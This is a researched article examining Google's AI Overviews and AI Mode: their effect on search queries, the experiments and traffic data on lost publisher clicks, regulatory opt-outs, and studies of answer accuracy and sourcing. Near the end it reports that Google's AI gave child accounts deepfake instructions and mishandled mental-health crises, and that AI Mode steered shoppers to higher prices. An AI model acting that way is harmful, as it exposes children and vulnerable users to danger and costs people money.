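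That quarter also included the end of the World Cup, which ran until 19 July. Pichai had already told investors that Search usage reached a record during the tournament, and the same months of 2025 had no World Cup. The tournament can't be the whole explanation, because it covered less than three weeks of the quarter and the five-year period also includes the World Cup of late 2022. The August change to AI Overviews fell in the same quarter, and Google says it led people to ask more follow-up questions. If Google counts each follow-up as a query, part of the increase in queries came from redesigning the page.

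In July, Pichai made the more careful claim that AI Mode drives an "incremental increase" in queries, meaning searches that people would not otherwise have made. Google is well placed to measure this because it can withhold a feature from a random group of users and compare their searches with everyone else's. But Pichai didn't say how Google had measured the increase or how large it was.

The July remarks also included the claim that Google's AI features send "billions" of clicks to websites a week. Judging that figure requires knowing how many AI answers Google showed. Two billion clicks would be a healthy rate for publishers if they came from four billion answers, but a poor one if they came from forty billion.

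### Whether more searches mean satisfied users

Suppose someone planning a weekend away in 2024 typed two searches and opened five websites. In 2026 the same person asks AI Mode six questions and opens one website, so Google's query count for the trip has tripled. Google's explanation would be that asking has become so easy that the person looks into things they would once have skipped, such as whether the museum is open on Monday. But the person may be asking Google for the same information they used to get by reading the websites, which is neutral for the user and bad for the websites. Or the first three answers may have missed the point and the person had to rephrase, in which case the extra queries are a sign of failure.

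The measures Pichai has mentioned would partly separate them. He told Patel that Google judges satisfaction by sessions, bounce rates and return visits over the long term.

Bounce-back is the weakest of these measures for judging AI answers. It works well for a page of links, where a quick return to Google suggests that the page didn't help. With an AI answer, people may not click a link at all, so there may be no bounce to measure. A fall in bounces could mean that the links are better or just that people open fewer of them. The nearest equivalent for AI Mode would be how often people rephrase a question they have just asked, which Pichai didn't mention.

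Return visits are more useful if Google counts them over weeks, because someone who gets a bad answer may try again an hour later, which can look like loyalty. Over several months, people who keep getting bad answers should stop returning, so long-term use is the best of the three measures for distinguishing useful answers from failed ones. It is still an imperfect measure for Google, because Google is the default search engine in Chrome and on many phones, and people can return out of habit.

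Data on return visits and long-term use wouldn't show whether people are asking new questions or adding follow-ups to old ones. To show that, Google would need to publish both the number of sessions and the number of queries per session. If sessions are growing, people are bringing more tasks to Google, but if only queries per session are growing, they are having longer conversations about the same tasks.

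Pichai said in April that people are "coming back to Search more" and that bounce clicks are "going down". A "significant portion" of AI Mode queries lead to a follow-up. Google hasn't given figures for any of these claims.

Even so, widespread failure is the least likely of the three explanations. People can easily switch to ChatGPT and other rivals, so if Google's answers usually disappointed them, its total queries should have begun to fall at some point since 2024. Instead, queries have grown faster. Outsiders can't tell how much of the growth comes from new value and how much from longer conversations, but it is probably some of each.

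Query growth is poor evidence that people prefer AI answers to the page of links, because Google shows AI Overviews to people who never asked for them. A permanent off switch would test that preference directly. If nearly everyone left the AI answers on, Google would have much better evidence. The number of people who use the Web filter would also be some evidence, though it would understate the demand for plain links.

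None of these measures would detect the problem with the Chromebook search. A shopper who trusts an overconfident recommendation asks nothing further, clicks on nothing they regret, and returns to Google the next time they need a laptop, so they appear in Google's data as a satisfied user.

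## The publishers' case, and what studies of clicks show

For more than two decades, websites have let Google copy their pages for free, and Google has sent them visitors in return. The sites make money by showing those visitors advertisements or selling them subscriptions. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, called this arrangement a "fundamental fair exchange" in a February 2026 court filing, according to PPC Land. Publishers argue that Google no longer honors the exchange, because it now uses the copied pages to write its own answers, which leave many readers with no reason to visit the sites.

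AI answers link to their sources, but publishers earn nothing from a link unless someone clicks it. The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), a British trade body whose members include Condé Nast and Hearst, complained about AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. It said they reduce sources to "citations rather than clicks", according to Digiday.

A publisher that refuses these terms has had to accept a weaker presence in ordinary search. A site that blocks Google's crawler to stay out of AI answers largely disappears from ordinary search too. Withholding a page's text preview also keeps the page out of AI answers, but its ordinary listing then loses the preview too and probably attracts fewer clicks. Penske calls this a "forced choice". The PPA puts Google's share of the British search market at 93%, so few publishers can do without Google.

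Calling the arrangement an "exchange" makes it sound more formal than it was. Google never promised any site a number of visitors, and it had been answering simple questions on its own page for years before AI Overviews. Someone who looks up when the clocks change and leaves after reading the answer wrongs nobody. The publishers' complaint is much stronger if AI answers greatly reduce their visits and those visits were worth having, and researchers have now tested both.

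Publishers have acted as if the answer to both questions is yes. On 30 June 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance, Movement for an Open Web and the legal campaign group Foxglove complained to the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Penske sued Google in a US federal court that September. Condé Nast's teams plan for Google Zero. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after losing more than half of its search traffic, and Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026. UCLA Anderson Review quotes "decimation of search traffic" as the reason for Vox's sales.

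### The experiments

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks on a desktop computer for up to two weeks.

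The extension also randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people it changed nothing. For 374 it removed every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

Because the extension detected the overviews it was hiding, Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search with and without an AI Overview. According to PPC Land's report on their revised paper of June 2026, people made 0.37 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites when an overview was on the page, and 0.62 when it was hidden. AI Overviews therefore cut these clicks by about 40% and raised the share of searches that ended without such a click from 54% to 73%. On searches where Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked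 about equally often, as expected if the groups were alike and the extension changed nothing else.

Nearly all of the loss came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where Google puts it more than 80% of the time. When it appeared lower down, people clicked as much as they did without it. Moving overviews down might not bring the clicks back, though, because Google may place them lower for different kinds of question. Hiding an overview also lifts the links up the page, so the experiment can't separate people who were satisfied with the answer from people who never scrolled past it.

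The 40% applies only to searches that trigger an AI Overview, which were about 41% of the total. Across all searches, the April draft of the paper reports 0.52 clicks per search for people who saw AI Overviews, 19% fewer than the 0.64 for people who didn't. Over the two weeks, that group made about 51 clicks per person, 15% fewer than the other group's 60. A site that gets most of its traffic from factual questions probably loses more than this, and a site whose readers search for it by name probably loses less. Agarwal and Sen found a clear effect on informational searches but none they could distinguish from zero on searches for a particular site or for something to buy, although they had far fewer of those.

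Over the two weeks of the experiment, people who saw AI Overviews made 16 clicks from the kinds of search that trigger an overview, while people who didn't see them made 23.5. Google might reply that people search more when the answers are better, so fewer clicks per search need not mean fewer clicks. But these totals already include the effect of any extra searching, which did not make up the difference within the two weeks. The experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether people searched more. People who saw the overviews made about five more searches each than people who didn't, on an average of 98, but the margin of error runs from about 22 more to 12 fewer.

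The June revision also tests Google's defence that the clicks lost to AI Overviews were worth little. Agarwal and Sen measured how often people returned to Google with the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. This is good evidence against Google's defence, because overviews would have prevented about two in five of the clicks made with them hidden. If those clicks had all been bounces, that group's bounce rate would have been at least 40%, and the gap between the groups would have been hard to miss.

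The two groups also rated Google Search equally, at about 4 out of 5, so people did not seem to miss the overviews. But a five-point rating is coarse, and an overview that saves someone ten seconds may be useful without changing it.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) had planned for 1,500 participants in their preregistration for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, but they fell short. The shortfall matters little for the main result, since they had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. A bigger limitation is that the participants were people who do paid online studies on a desktop computer, who may search differently from everyone else, and the experiment didn't cover phones. It also ended six months before Google began automatically opening some overviews to full length, which has probably increased the loss of clicks.

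Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and three colleagues published a second experiment on 18 August 2026, which Lazuk (2026) discusses for marketers in *Examining New Research*. The paper's title states the same two conclusions, that AI in search reduces referrals to publishers and doesn't improve the user's experience. Because two separate teams ran the experiments, a quirk of one extension or one set of volunteers is less likely to explain the results.

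### How a raw comparison can exaggerate the loss

Without an experiment, the obvious method is to compare searches that produced an AI Overview with searches that didn't. This comparison can be badly misleading if Google shows overviews mostly on questions that never led to many clicks.

Suppose people make 1,000 searches. Half are quick questions, such as the height of a mountain, and the other half need research. Without an AI Overview, 20% of the quick questions and 80% of the research searches would lead to a click. Suppose also that an AI Overview cuts the click rate by a quarter in both cases, to 15% and 60%, and that Google shows one for most of the quick questions but few of the others.

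| | Quick questions | Research questions | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI Overview | 400 searches, 60 clicks | 100 searches, 60 clicks | 120 out of 500, or 24% |
| Without one | 100 searches, 20 clicks | 400 searches, 320 clicks | 340 out of 500, or 68% |

Comparing 24% with 68% suggests that AI Overviews reduce clicks by 65%. The true reduction is 25%, and the rest of the gap existed before AI Overviews were introduced. This problem, called selection bias, may also affect other comparisons. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), for example, cites an analysis in which the median share of searches without a click was 80% with an AI Overview and 60% without one.

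The bias is small in Agarwal and Sen's sample. In the April draft, when overviews were hidden, searches that would have had one produced 0.61 clicks each, and other searches 0.66. So Google was not picking questions that people rarely clicked on anyway. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview produced 0.38 clicks and those without produced 0.63, a raw difference of 40%, close to the draft's experimental estimate of 38%. Dismissing a raw comparison from 2026 on these grounds therefore requires a reason to think its searches differ from those in the experiment. The objection is stronger for 2024, when Google showed overviews on a smaller and different set of questions.

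### Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, could not assign AI Overviews at random, so they used the fact that Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024, well before Germany or France. They studied about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German, and about 530,000 in both English and French. For each article, they compared monthly visits from search engines before and after the launch, between December 2023 and December 2024.

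After the launch, average search traffic to the English articles was 84.3% of its earlier level. For the German versions of the same articles, the figure was 89.2%, even though few of their readers had AI Overviews. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.945, so English traffic was 5.45% lower than it would have been if it had fallen at the German rate. The same comparison with the French versions gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss to English Wikipedia at about 100 million visits a month.

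The English logs show a fall of nearly 16%, and the German logs show a fall about two-thirds as large. Someone who looked only at the English logs might have blamed the whole fall on AI.

The 5% loss and the experiment's 40% measure different things. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews on only some searches. If the whole loss fell on American readers, it would be 12% to 14% of their visits, not far from the experiment's 15% to 19% across all searches. This crude adjustment probably overestimates the American loss, because AI Overviews reached other countries with English-speaking readers later in 2024. The two studies' results are still much closer than their headline figures.

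The main weakness is that anything else that reduced searching in English but not in German or French, such as faster take-up of ChatGPT in the United States, would look like an effect of AI Overviews.

### Pew's browsing panel

Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the 68,879 different Google searches in those records. They fetched the results pages on 10 and 11 April and found an AI Overview on about 18% of them.

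Pew found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They followed a link inside the overview in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. These click rates are much lower than the experiment's because Pew counted only the next page that someone opened, and measured visits to results pages, not searches. The relative drop of 47% is a fairer comparison with the experiment's 40%.

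This is a raw comparison, and Chapekis and colleagues say they can't establish cause. They tried to correct for selection bias by adjusting for each person's habits, the length of the query, whether it opened with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. For plain keyword searches, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared. The gap narrowed as queries got longer.

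Google publicly objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as quoted by PPC Land. The method did have one flaw, because Pew fetched the results pages up to six weeks after people made the searches. Some pages it recorded as having an overview may therefore not have had one at the time. But random errors of this kind usually make a difference between two groups look smaller. Pew's result also agrees with the later experiments, which don't have this flaw.

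### Publishers' traffic logs

The most dramatic numbers come from publishers and the companies that serve them. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports what DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, told the CMA. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers. Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers* summarises figures that seem to come from Chartbeat, which measures website audiences.

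| Measured by | Reported by | Period | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, a maker of search software | PPC Land | Published April 2025 and February 2026 | Clicks on top-ranked pages down 34.5%, then 58%, when an AI Overview appears | No random assignment |
| Seer Interactive, a marketing agency | PPC Land | June 2024 to September 2025 | Click rate on searches with an AI Overview down 61% | Covers 42 organisations, all clients of one agency |
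| Digital Content Next | *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Eight weeks in mid-2025, against a year earlier | Median fall of 10% in visits from Google search | Short period, premium publishers only |
| PPA | Digiday | Year on year | Click rates down 10% to 25% at many titles, even where rankings held | The complainant gathered the evidence |
| DMG Media | Abu-Fadel | 2025 | Click rates down by as much as 89% | A worst case, not an average |
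| Chartbeat | Briefly | One year | Visits from Google search down 34% | Includes losses from every cause |
| Business Insider | UCLA Anderson Review | April 2022 to April 2025 | Search traffic down 55% | Two of the three years came before AI Overviews |

None of these figures can isolate the effect of AI answers. Seer, for example, found that clicks on advertisements fell by 68%, even more than clicks on ordinary links, but Agarwal and Sen found no change in advertising clicks when they hid the overviews. Something other than the overviews probably reduced advertising clicks among Seer's clients, and it may have reduced their ordinary clicks too.

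Chatbots are one possible explanation. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. About five to seven months after starting to use ChatGPT, households were making about 39% fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo than households that had not yet started. Shi and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the whole decline, since people may start using it when their needs change. In any case, no more than about 8% of households used ChatGPT in any month. If all of those households had cut their searches by 39%, and had previously searched about as much as everyone else, total searches would have fallen by only 3%, which can't account for a loss of a third. Chatbots may explain more by now, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google.

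Publishers' logs are still the best record of how much traffic they have lost, whoever is to blame. They also show that the loss is proportionally greatest for small publishers, which have the least to fall back on. According to Briefly, traffic fell by about 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. In the Digital Content Next survey, twice as many publishers reported a decline as reported a gain.

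Industry sources disagree on whether the effect is growing. Ahrefs' estimate rose from 34.5% to 58% in under a year. But data from Semrush, another maker of search software, cited by AdExchanger, show that the share of searches without a click fell from over 45% to 38% between January and October 2025 for keywords with AI Overviews. Google was extending overviews to more kinds of search in that period, so Semrush may have been measuring a different mix of questions by the end, which would be a selection bias in Google's favour.

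A widely cited analysis by the research company SparkToro found that 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to another website, UCLA Anderson Review reports. AI does not cause most searches without a click. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of all searches ended without one even when the extension hid every AI Overview. Shi and colleagues' households followed a link after only 31% of their Google searches in 2024 and 2025, which leaves 69% without a click. That is close to SparkToro's figure, but the methods differ, so the match doesn't show that nothing has changed.

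### AI Mode

Nearly all of this evidence is about AI Overviews. For AI Mode, the best source is the third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, though they treat its results as exploratory. People in this group made about a third fewer clicks per search than people who saw Google as usual (0.36 compared with 0.53). In the April draft, they made 44% fewer than people who saw no AI Overviews.

Far more people dropped out of this group than out of the other two. Some uninstalled the extension, and others bypassed it to get a page of plain links. Those who remained were no longer a random selection, and they still rated their satisfaction more than a point lower out of five. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which tends to make AI Mode look better for publishers than it is.

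These people had not chosen AI Mode, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how today's users behave, but a better one to what would happen if Google switched everyone over, the possibility the Hard Fork host raised. The product has changed since January, and people might get used to it, but losing a third of clicks across all searches, on top of those already lost to AI Overviews, would be very serious for publishers.

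Even then, AI Mode would send other sites far more visitors than a chatbot does. About 30% of the AI Mode conversations led to at least one click on an outside site. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to another site, though many of the sessions they studied were for tasks such as drafting a letter, with nothing to click on.

Some sites have gained from AI search, though AI Mode seems to have reduced that gain. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) examines Reddit, a discussion site that AI Overviews cite often. It uses Reddit's adult communities, which Google's AI answers don't refer to, to estimate what would have happened without AI. Commenting in the other communities rose after AI Overviews arrived, then fell part of the way back after AI Mode was introduced. The fall was greatest in communities about things people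 have to try before they can judge. One explanation is that readers who used to go to Reddit for other people's experiences can now ask AI Mode a follow-up question instead. The study counts comments, not visits from Google, so it is indirect evidence about clicks.

### Google's reply

Google has answered the studies mostly by disputing their methods. Besides objecting to Pew's study, it rejects the measure of search visits used in the Wikipedia estimate, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, questioned studies of falling traffic on a podcast in May 2025 and said that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

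Google's positive case is Reid's claim that total clicks have stayed stable while their quality has gone up. Total clicks could be stable even if the experiments are right. If AI Overviews lower clicks per search by 15% to 19%, Google needs about 17% to 23% more searches to keep the total level, and it hasn't published how fast searches are growing. A stable total also wouldn't help a magazine whose readers now go to Reddit, and it wouldn't show that AI Overviews do no harm, because the total might have risen without them.

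The claim about quality has less support. According to PPC Land, Reid said that people who click after seeing an AI Overview are more ready to buy and stay longer on the site. Agarwal and Sen looked for longer visits and found none. They did not measure purchases, so Reid could still be right about those. A shop might not mind losing visitors who only browse if it kept its buyers, but that would not help a news site that depends on advertising.

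Google could settle much of this with its own data, but it has released far too little of it. Search Console, its free service for website owners, now has a report on how often a site's links appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The report was available to all sites by 31 August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. These appearances are the "citations" that the PPA complained about. To check Reid's claim, a publisher would need to know how many people clicked its links, and how many did so in similar searches without an AI answer.

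### The right to refuse

*Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) describes Google's newest control, a Search Console setting that keeps a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves it eligible for ordinary results. Google announced the setting on 3 June 2026, the day the CMA ordered it to offer such a choice. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) reports that Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027, and must then publish a compliance report every six months. Google began testing the setting with a limited number of British sites and plans to extend it worldwide, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (CBINEWS, 2026).

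The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' work for AI without paying them fairly or giving them a workable way to refuse. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the investigation was still open on 20 November 2026, as were inquiries in Brazil and India.

American publishers have gained the least. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to order an opt-out. No publisher had testified, and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied that evidence, too late for that case. Penske filed a suit on 12 September 2025, but Abu-Fadel reported this October that publishers' legal challenges had stalled.

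Even if publishers can opt out freely, they may not win readers back. If one newspaper opts out, Google can write the same answer from its competitors' pages and put it above the newspaper's link. Agarwal and Sen make this point in an essay for ProMarket, and also suggest more prominent source links and licensing payments. The British order includes no payment, as Tim Cowen of Movement for an Open Web complained in remarks quoted by Stronach in *Study*. An opt-out would give publishers real bargaining power only if enough of them used it together to make Google's answers worse.

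## Whether AI answers are good enough to replace a list of links

Publishers' losses would be easier to defend if readers were getting better answers, and supporters of AI answers think they are. A list of links leaves readers to open multiple pages and piece the information together, and it works poorly for questions with several conditions. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, often starts with chatbots and AI Mode on subjects outside his expertise, partly because they can find debunkings written in other languages, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

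Critics reply that a single fluent answer hides disagreement between sources, makes mistakes hard to notice, and gets people out of the habit of checking. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, grants that a direct answer is often the better experience. But in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, an On Point radio programme from May 2026, he says that false information can appear among accurate statements, all written with the same confidence. When Patel searched for the best Chromebook, he knew that Reddit and The New York Times contradicted Google's overview only because their results were on the same page.

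Few people compared several pages even without AI Overviews, which weakens the worry about checking. When Agarwal and Sen hid every AI Overview, half of all searches still ended without a click to another site, and the other half averaged fewer than 1.3 clicks. But people did decide which site to believe and could see its name, and an AI answer largely makes that decision for them.

An AI answer can fail by stating something false, by stating something true that its links don't support, or by drawing on a one-sided choice of sources. These failures need different tests, and an answer can pass one test while failing another.

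### False statements

The New York Times commissioned the best-known accuracy test from Oumi, an AI start-up, and published the results in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions, and had GPT-5 compare each AI Overview with the correct answer. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The common summary that a tenth of AI Overviews are wrong therefore refers to Gemini 3's results on difficult questions in February.

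In one case, Google was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Its AI overview wrongly stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him among its 165 inductees.

Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The wrong answers can't change the result very much. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a smaller, fact-checked version that Google prefers. Three points would lower the error rate from 9% to about 6%. Other critics distrusted the use of one AI to grade another. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but on a small sample, and the one example it gives covers only 25 overviews.

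Adriance's point about real searches is stronger. SimpleQA questions are harder than most Google searches, and each has one short answer, so the test doesn't measure how AI Overviews handle questions on which sources disagree. Mistakes elsewhere in an overview also don't affect its score. Search Engine Land mentions an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. The overview would count as correct if the question was about his age.

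*Measuring Google AI Overviews* used more typical searches, taken from Google's public lists of trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used another model, Grok 4.1, to compare each claim with the pages Google cited. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its sources said the crew would loop around it without entering orbit. Overviews averaged about 13 claims each, so if errors were spread randomly, roughly 30% of overviews would contain at least one contradicted claim. Errors probably cluster in some overviews, which would make the true share lower.

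The headline totals of wrong answers deserve little weight. The Times article multiplied Oumi's error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an overview, and got tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, or about 450 billion a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives up to 225 billion. If overviews appear on about 42% of searches, as in the April draft of Agarwal and Sen's paper, the total is about 190 billion. If they appear on only 14%, the rate for trending queries, it is about 60 billion. All four figures assume that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

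News seems to be more difficult for AI than settled facts. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. They found a major accuracy problem in 20% of the answers and at least one significant problem of some kind in 45%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes mainly to poor sourcing.

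These figures are often quoted against Google Search, but the study tested the Gemini assistant, not AI Overviews or AI Mode. It also came out in October 2025, before AI Overviews moved to Gemini 3. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in a BBC study in February 2025, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Some caution is warranted because the raters were journalists whose employers compete with AI assistants for audiences, though journalists are also well qualified to judge whether an answer misreports their work.

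### True statements that the links don't support

A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The AI Overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the pages it cited recommended. The example comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which tested 3,611 health questions. The advice could still be right, but a worried parent who checks the links, as Google recommends, can't find out from them.

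Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found a more trivial case, in which an overview listed tickets for the Coachella festival as available on AXS, a ticket-selling site. This may well be true, but no cited page mentioned AXS.

Three teams have measured how often this happens, with very different results:

| Study | Date and model | Questions | What the team checked claims against | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
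| Oumi | February 2026, Gemini 3 | Difficult facts | The passages Google's links point to | 67% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | March–April 2026, Gemini (version not given) | Trending searches | The full text of the cited pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026, Gemini (version not given) | Health | The cited pages | About 57% |

Much of the gap between Oumi's result and the trending-query study's is probably due to method. A claim that appears three paragraphs below the linked passage fails Oumi's test but passes the other. The health figure is uncertain, ranging from 45% to 69%, because Agnoli and colleagues had to correct for software that judged support more strictly than human readers did. Their questions were also longer and more complicated. Even the most favourable study found about one claim in nine unsupported.

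Oumi also found that as accuracy improved, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported.

This seems odd if the model writes its answers from the pages it retrieves. In the health study, overviews with well-supported claims scored no higher on physician-written marking schemes than those with poorly supported claims, and the 320 that cited nothing did about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the retrieved pages, or may write an answer first and then look for matching links. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If either is right, a link is often closer to suggested reading than to a source for the answer.

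Google also leaves out links more often where readers most need them. In the health study, 17.6% of the overviews for high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. Much of this difference disappeared when the team looked only at short questions, which are closer to ordinary searches.

### One-sided sources

Germain published a blog post ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship he had invented. A day later he asked Google about the subject, and its AI answer named him first among half a dozen journalists and mentioned his win. A classic results page would probably have shown the same post, but under the name of his own website, which would have given readers a good reason to doubt the claim.

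Adriance called most examples of this kind "unrealistic searches", and popular subjects do have many competing pages. But plenty of real searches are about small subjects, such as the best accountant in a particular town, where one self-promoting page could strongly influence the answer.

An answer can also give both sides while sourcing them unevenly. On the program On Point, the presenter Meghna Chakrabarti asked AI Mode whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy. It listed arguments for each view, but the arguments that the rulings did harm had only one link beside them, to an Instagram page. A side panel also listed The Washington Post and the National Constitution Center.

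On average, the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews don't seem worse than those its ranking puts on the first page of results. For trending queries, the cited sites scored 0.73 out of 1 for credibility, compared with 0.61 for the first-page sites. The citations were also more varied. The ten most-cited sites accounted for 30% of the overviews' links but 55% of the links on results pages. An earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo, which used broader credibility categories, found the overviews' sources less credible.

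In the health study, the overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results. They drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and public health services. Their sources scored lower on four of six quality criteria, though the differences were small. These measures don't assess whether the sources cover both sides of a dispute.

The best evidence about AI Mode itself comes from shopping. *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a study in which the same products were on average 21.6% more expensive in AI Mode than in traditional search, which would add about $130 to the price of a $600 laptop. In October, *Think AI found the best deal?* (Broderick, 2026) covered a study by ProductRise, possibly the same one, which suggests that AI Mode may not show the cheapest products. A test that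 looked only for false statements would miss this problem, because shoppers could pay more than they need to even if every price shown were accurate.

### What the same error rate costs

Suppose Google answers a thousand trivia questions, a thousand questions about what to buy and a thousand about symptoms, and 10% of the answers in each group are wrong. The hundred wrong trivia answers do almost no harm, even if everyone believes them. If each of the hundred wrong shopping answers costs the buyer $30, the total is $3,000, less whatever people recover by returning things. Of the hundred people who get wrong answers about symptoms, perhaps 95 come to no harm because they see a doctor anyway or the mistake doesn't matter. If the other five delay treatment for something serious, the harm to them outweighs all the rest.

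The rate also changes with the subject and the standard. Agnoli and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, in which physicians write a marking scheme for each question. GPT-4.1 did the marking. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed, which is close to Oumi's figure for trivia. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, such as advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for those questions, 22.2% made at least one of the named claims.

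That is about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those in the study. The 22.2% applies only to questions where physicians had foreseen a particular mistake, so it does not mean that a fifth of Google's health answers are dangerous. The questions were also much longer than ordinary searches, averaging 44 words.

Omissions were a more common failing, accounting for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. The overviews earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, partly because the marking scheme was designed for slightly longer chatbot replies. They did best in emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases, or all but about 21.

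Even a low error rate could harm children. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and rated both AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk". The AI completed homework, offered instructions for making deepfakes and mishandled questions from people in a mental health crisis. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* that Google called the queries "ambiguous and contrived". Testers who deliberately look for dangerous answers can show that they exist, but not how often an ordinary child would see them.

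### Whether people do better with links

A 10% error rate favors a list of links only if people using links make fewer mistakes. Oumi didn't test how often people find the right answer from ordinary search results. Agnoli and colleagues graded the quality of the top five pages, but not the advice a reader would take from them.

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, compared chatbots with search engines more directly. They wrote 30 questions, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. According to Abu-Fadel, six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%. Four search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. The test was lenient towards the search engines, because a results page failed only if its relevant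 links offered only false information.

However, the AI summaries above the results failed more often than the links. NPR combined 62 summaries from different search engines. Bing's were the worst, failing on most of the questions where they appeared. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Google disputed the method and called the queries "rare". Thirty questions about propaganda are certainly not typical, but they are a fair test of whether a list of links protects people from false claims, and the links often failed to do so.

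In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy, before AI Overviews moved to Gemini 3. They found medical safeguards in only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of the older featured snippets.

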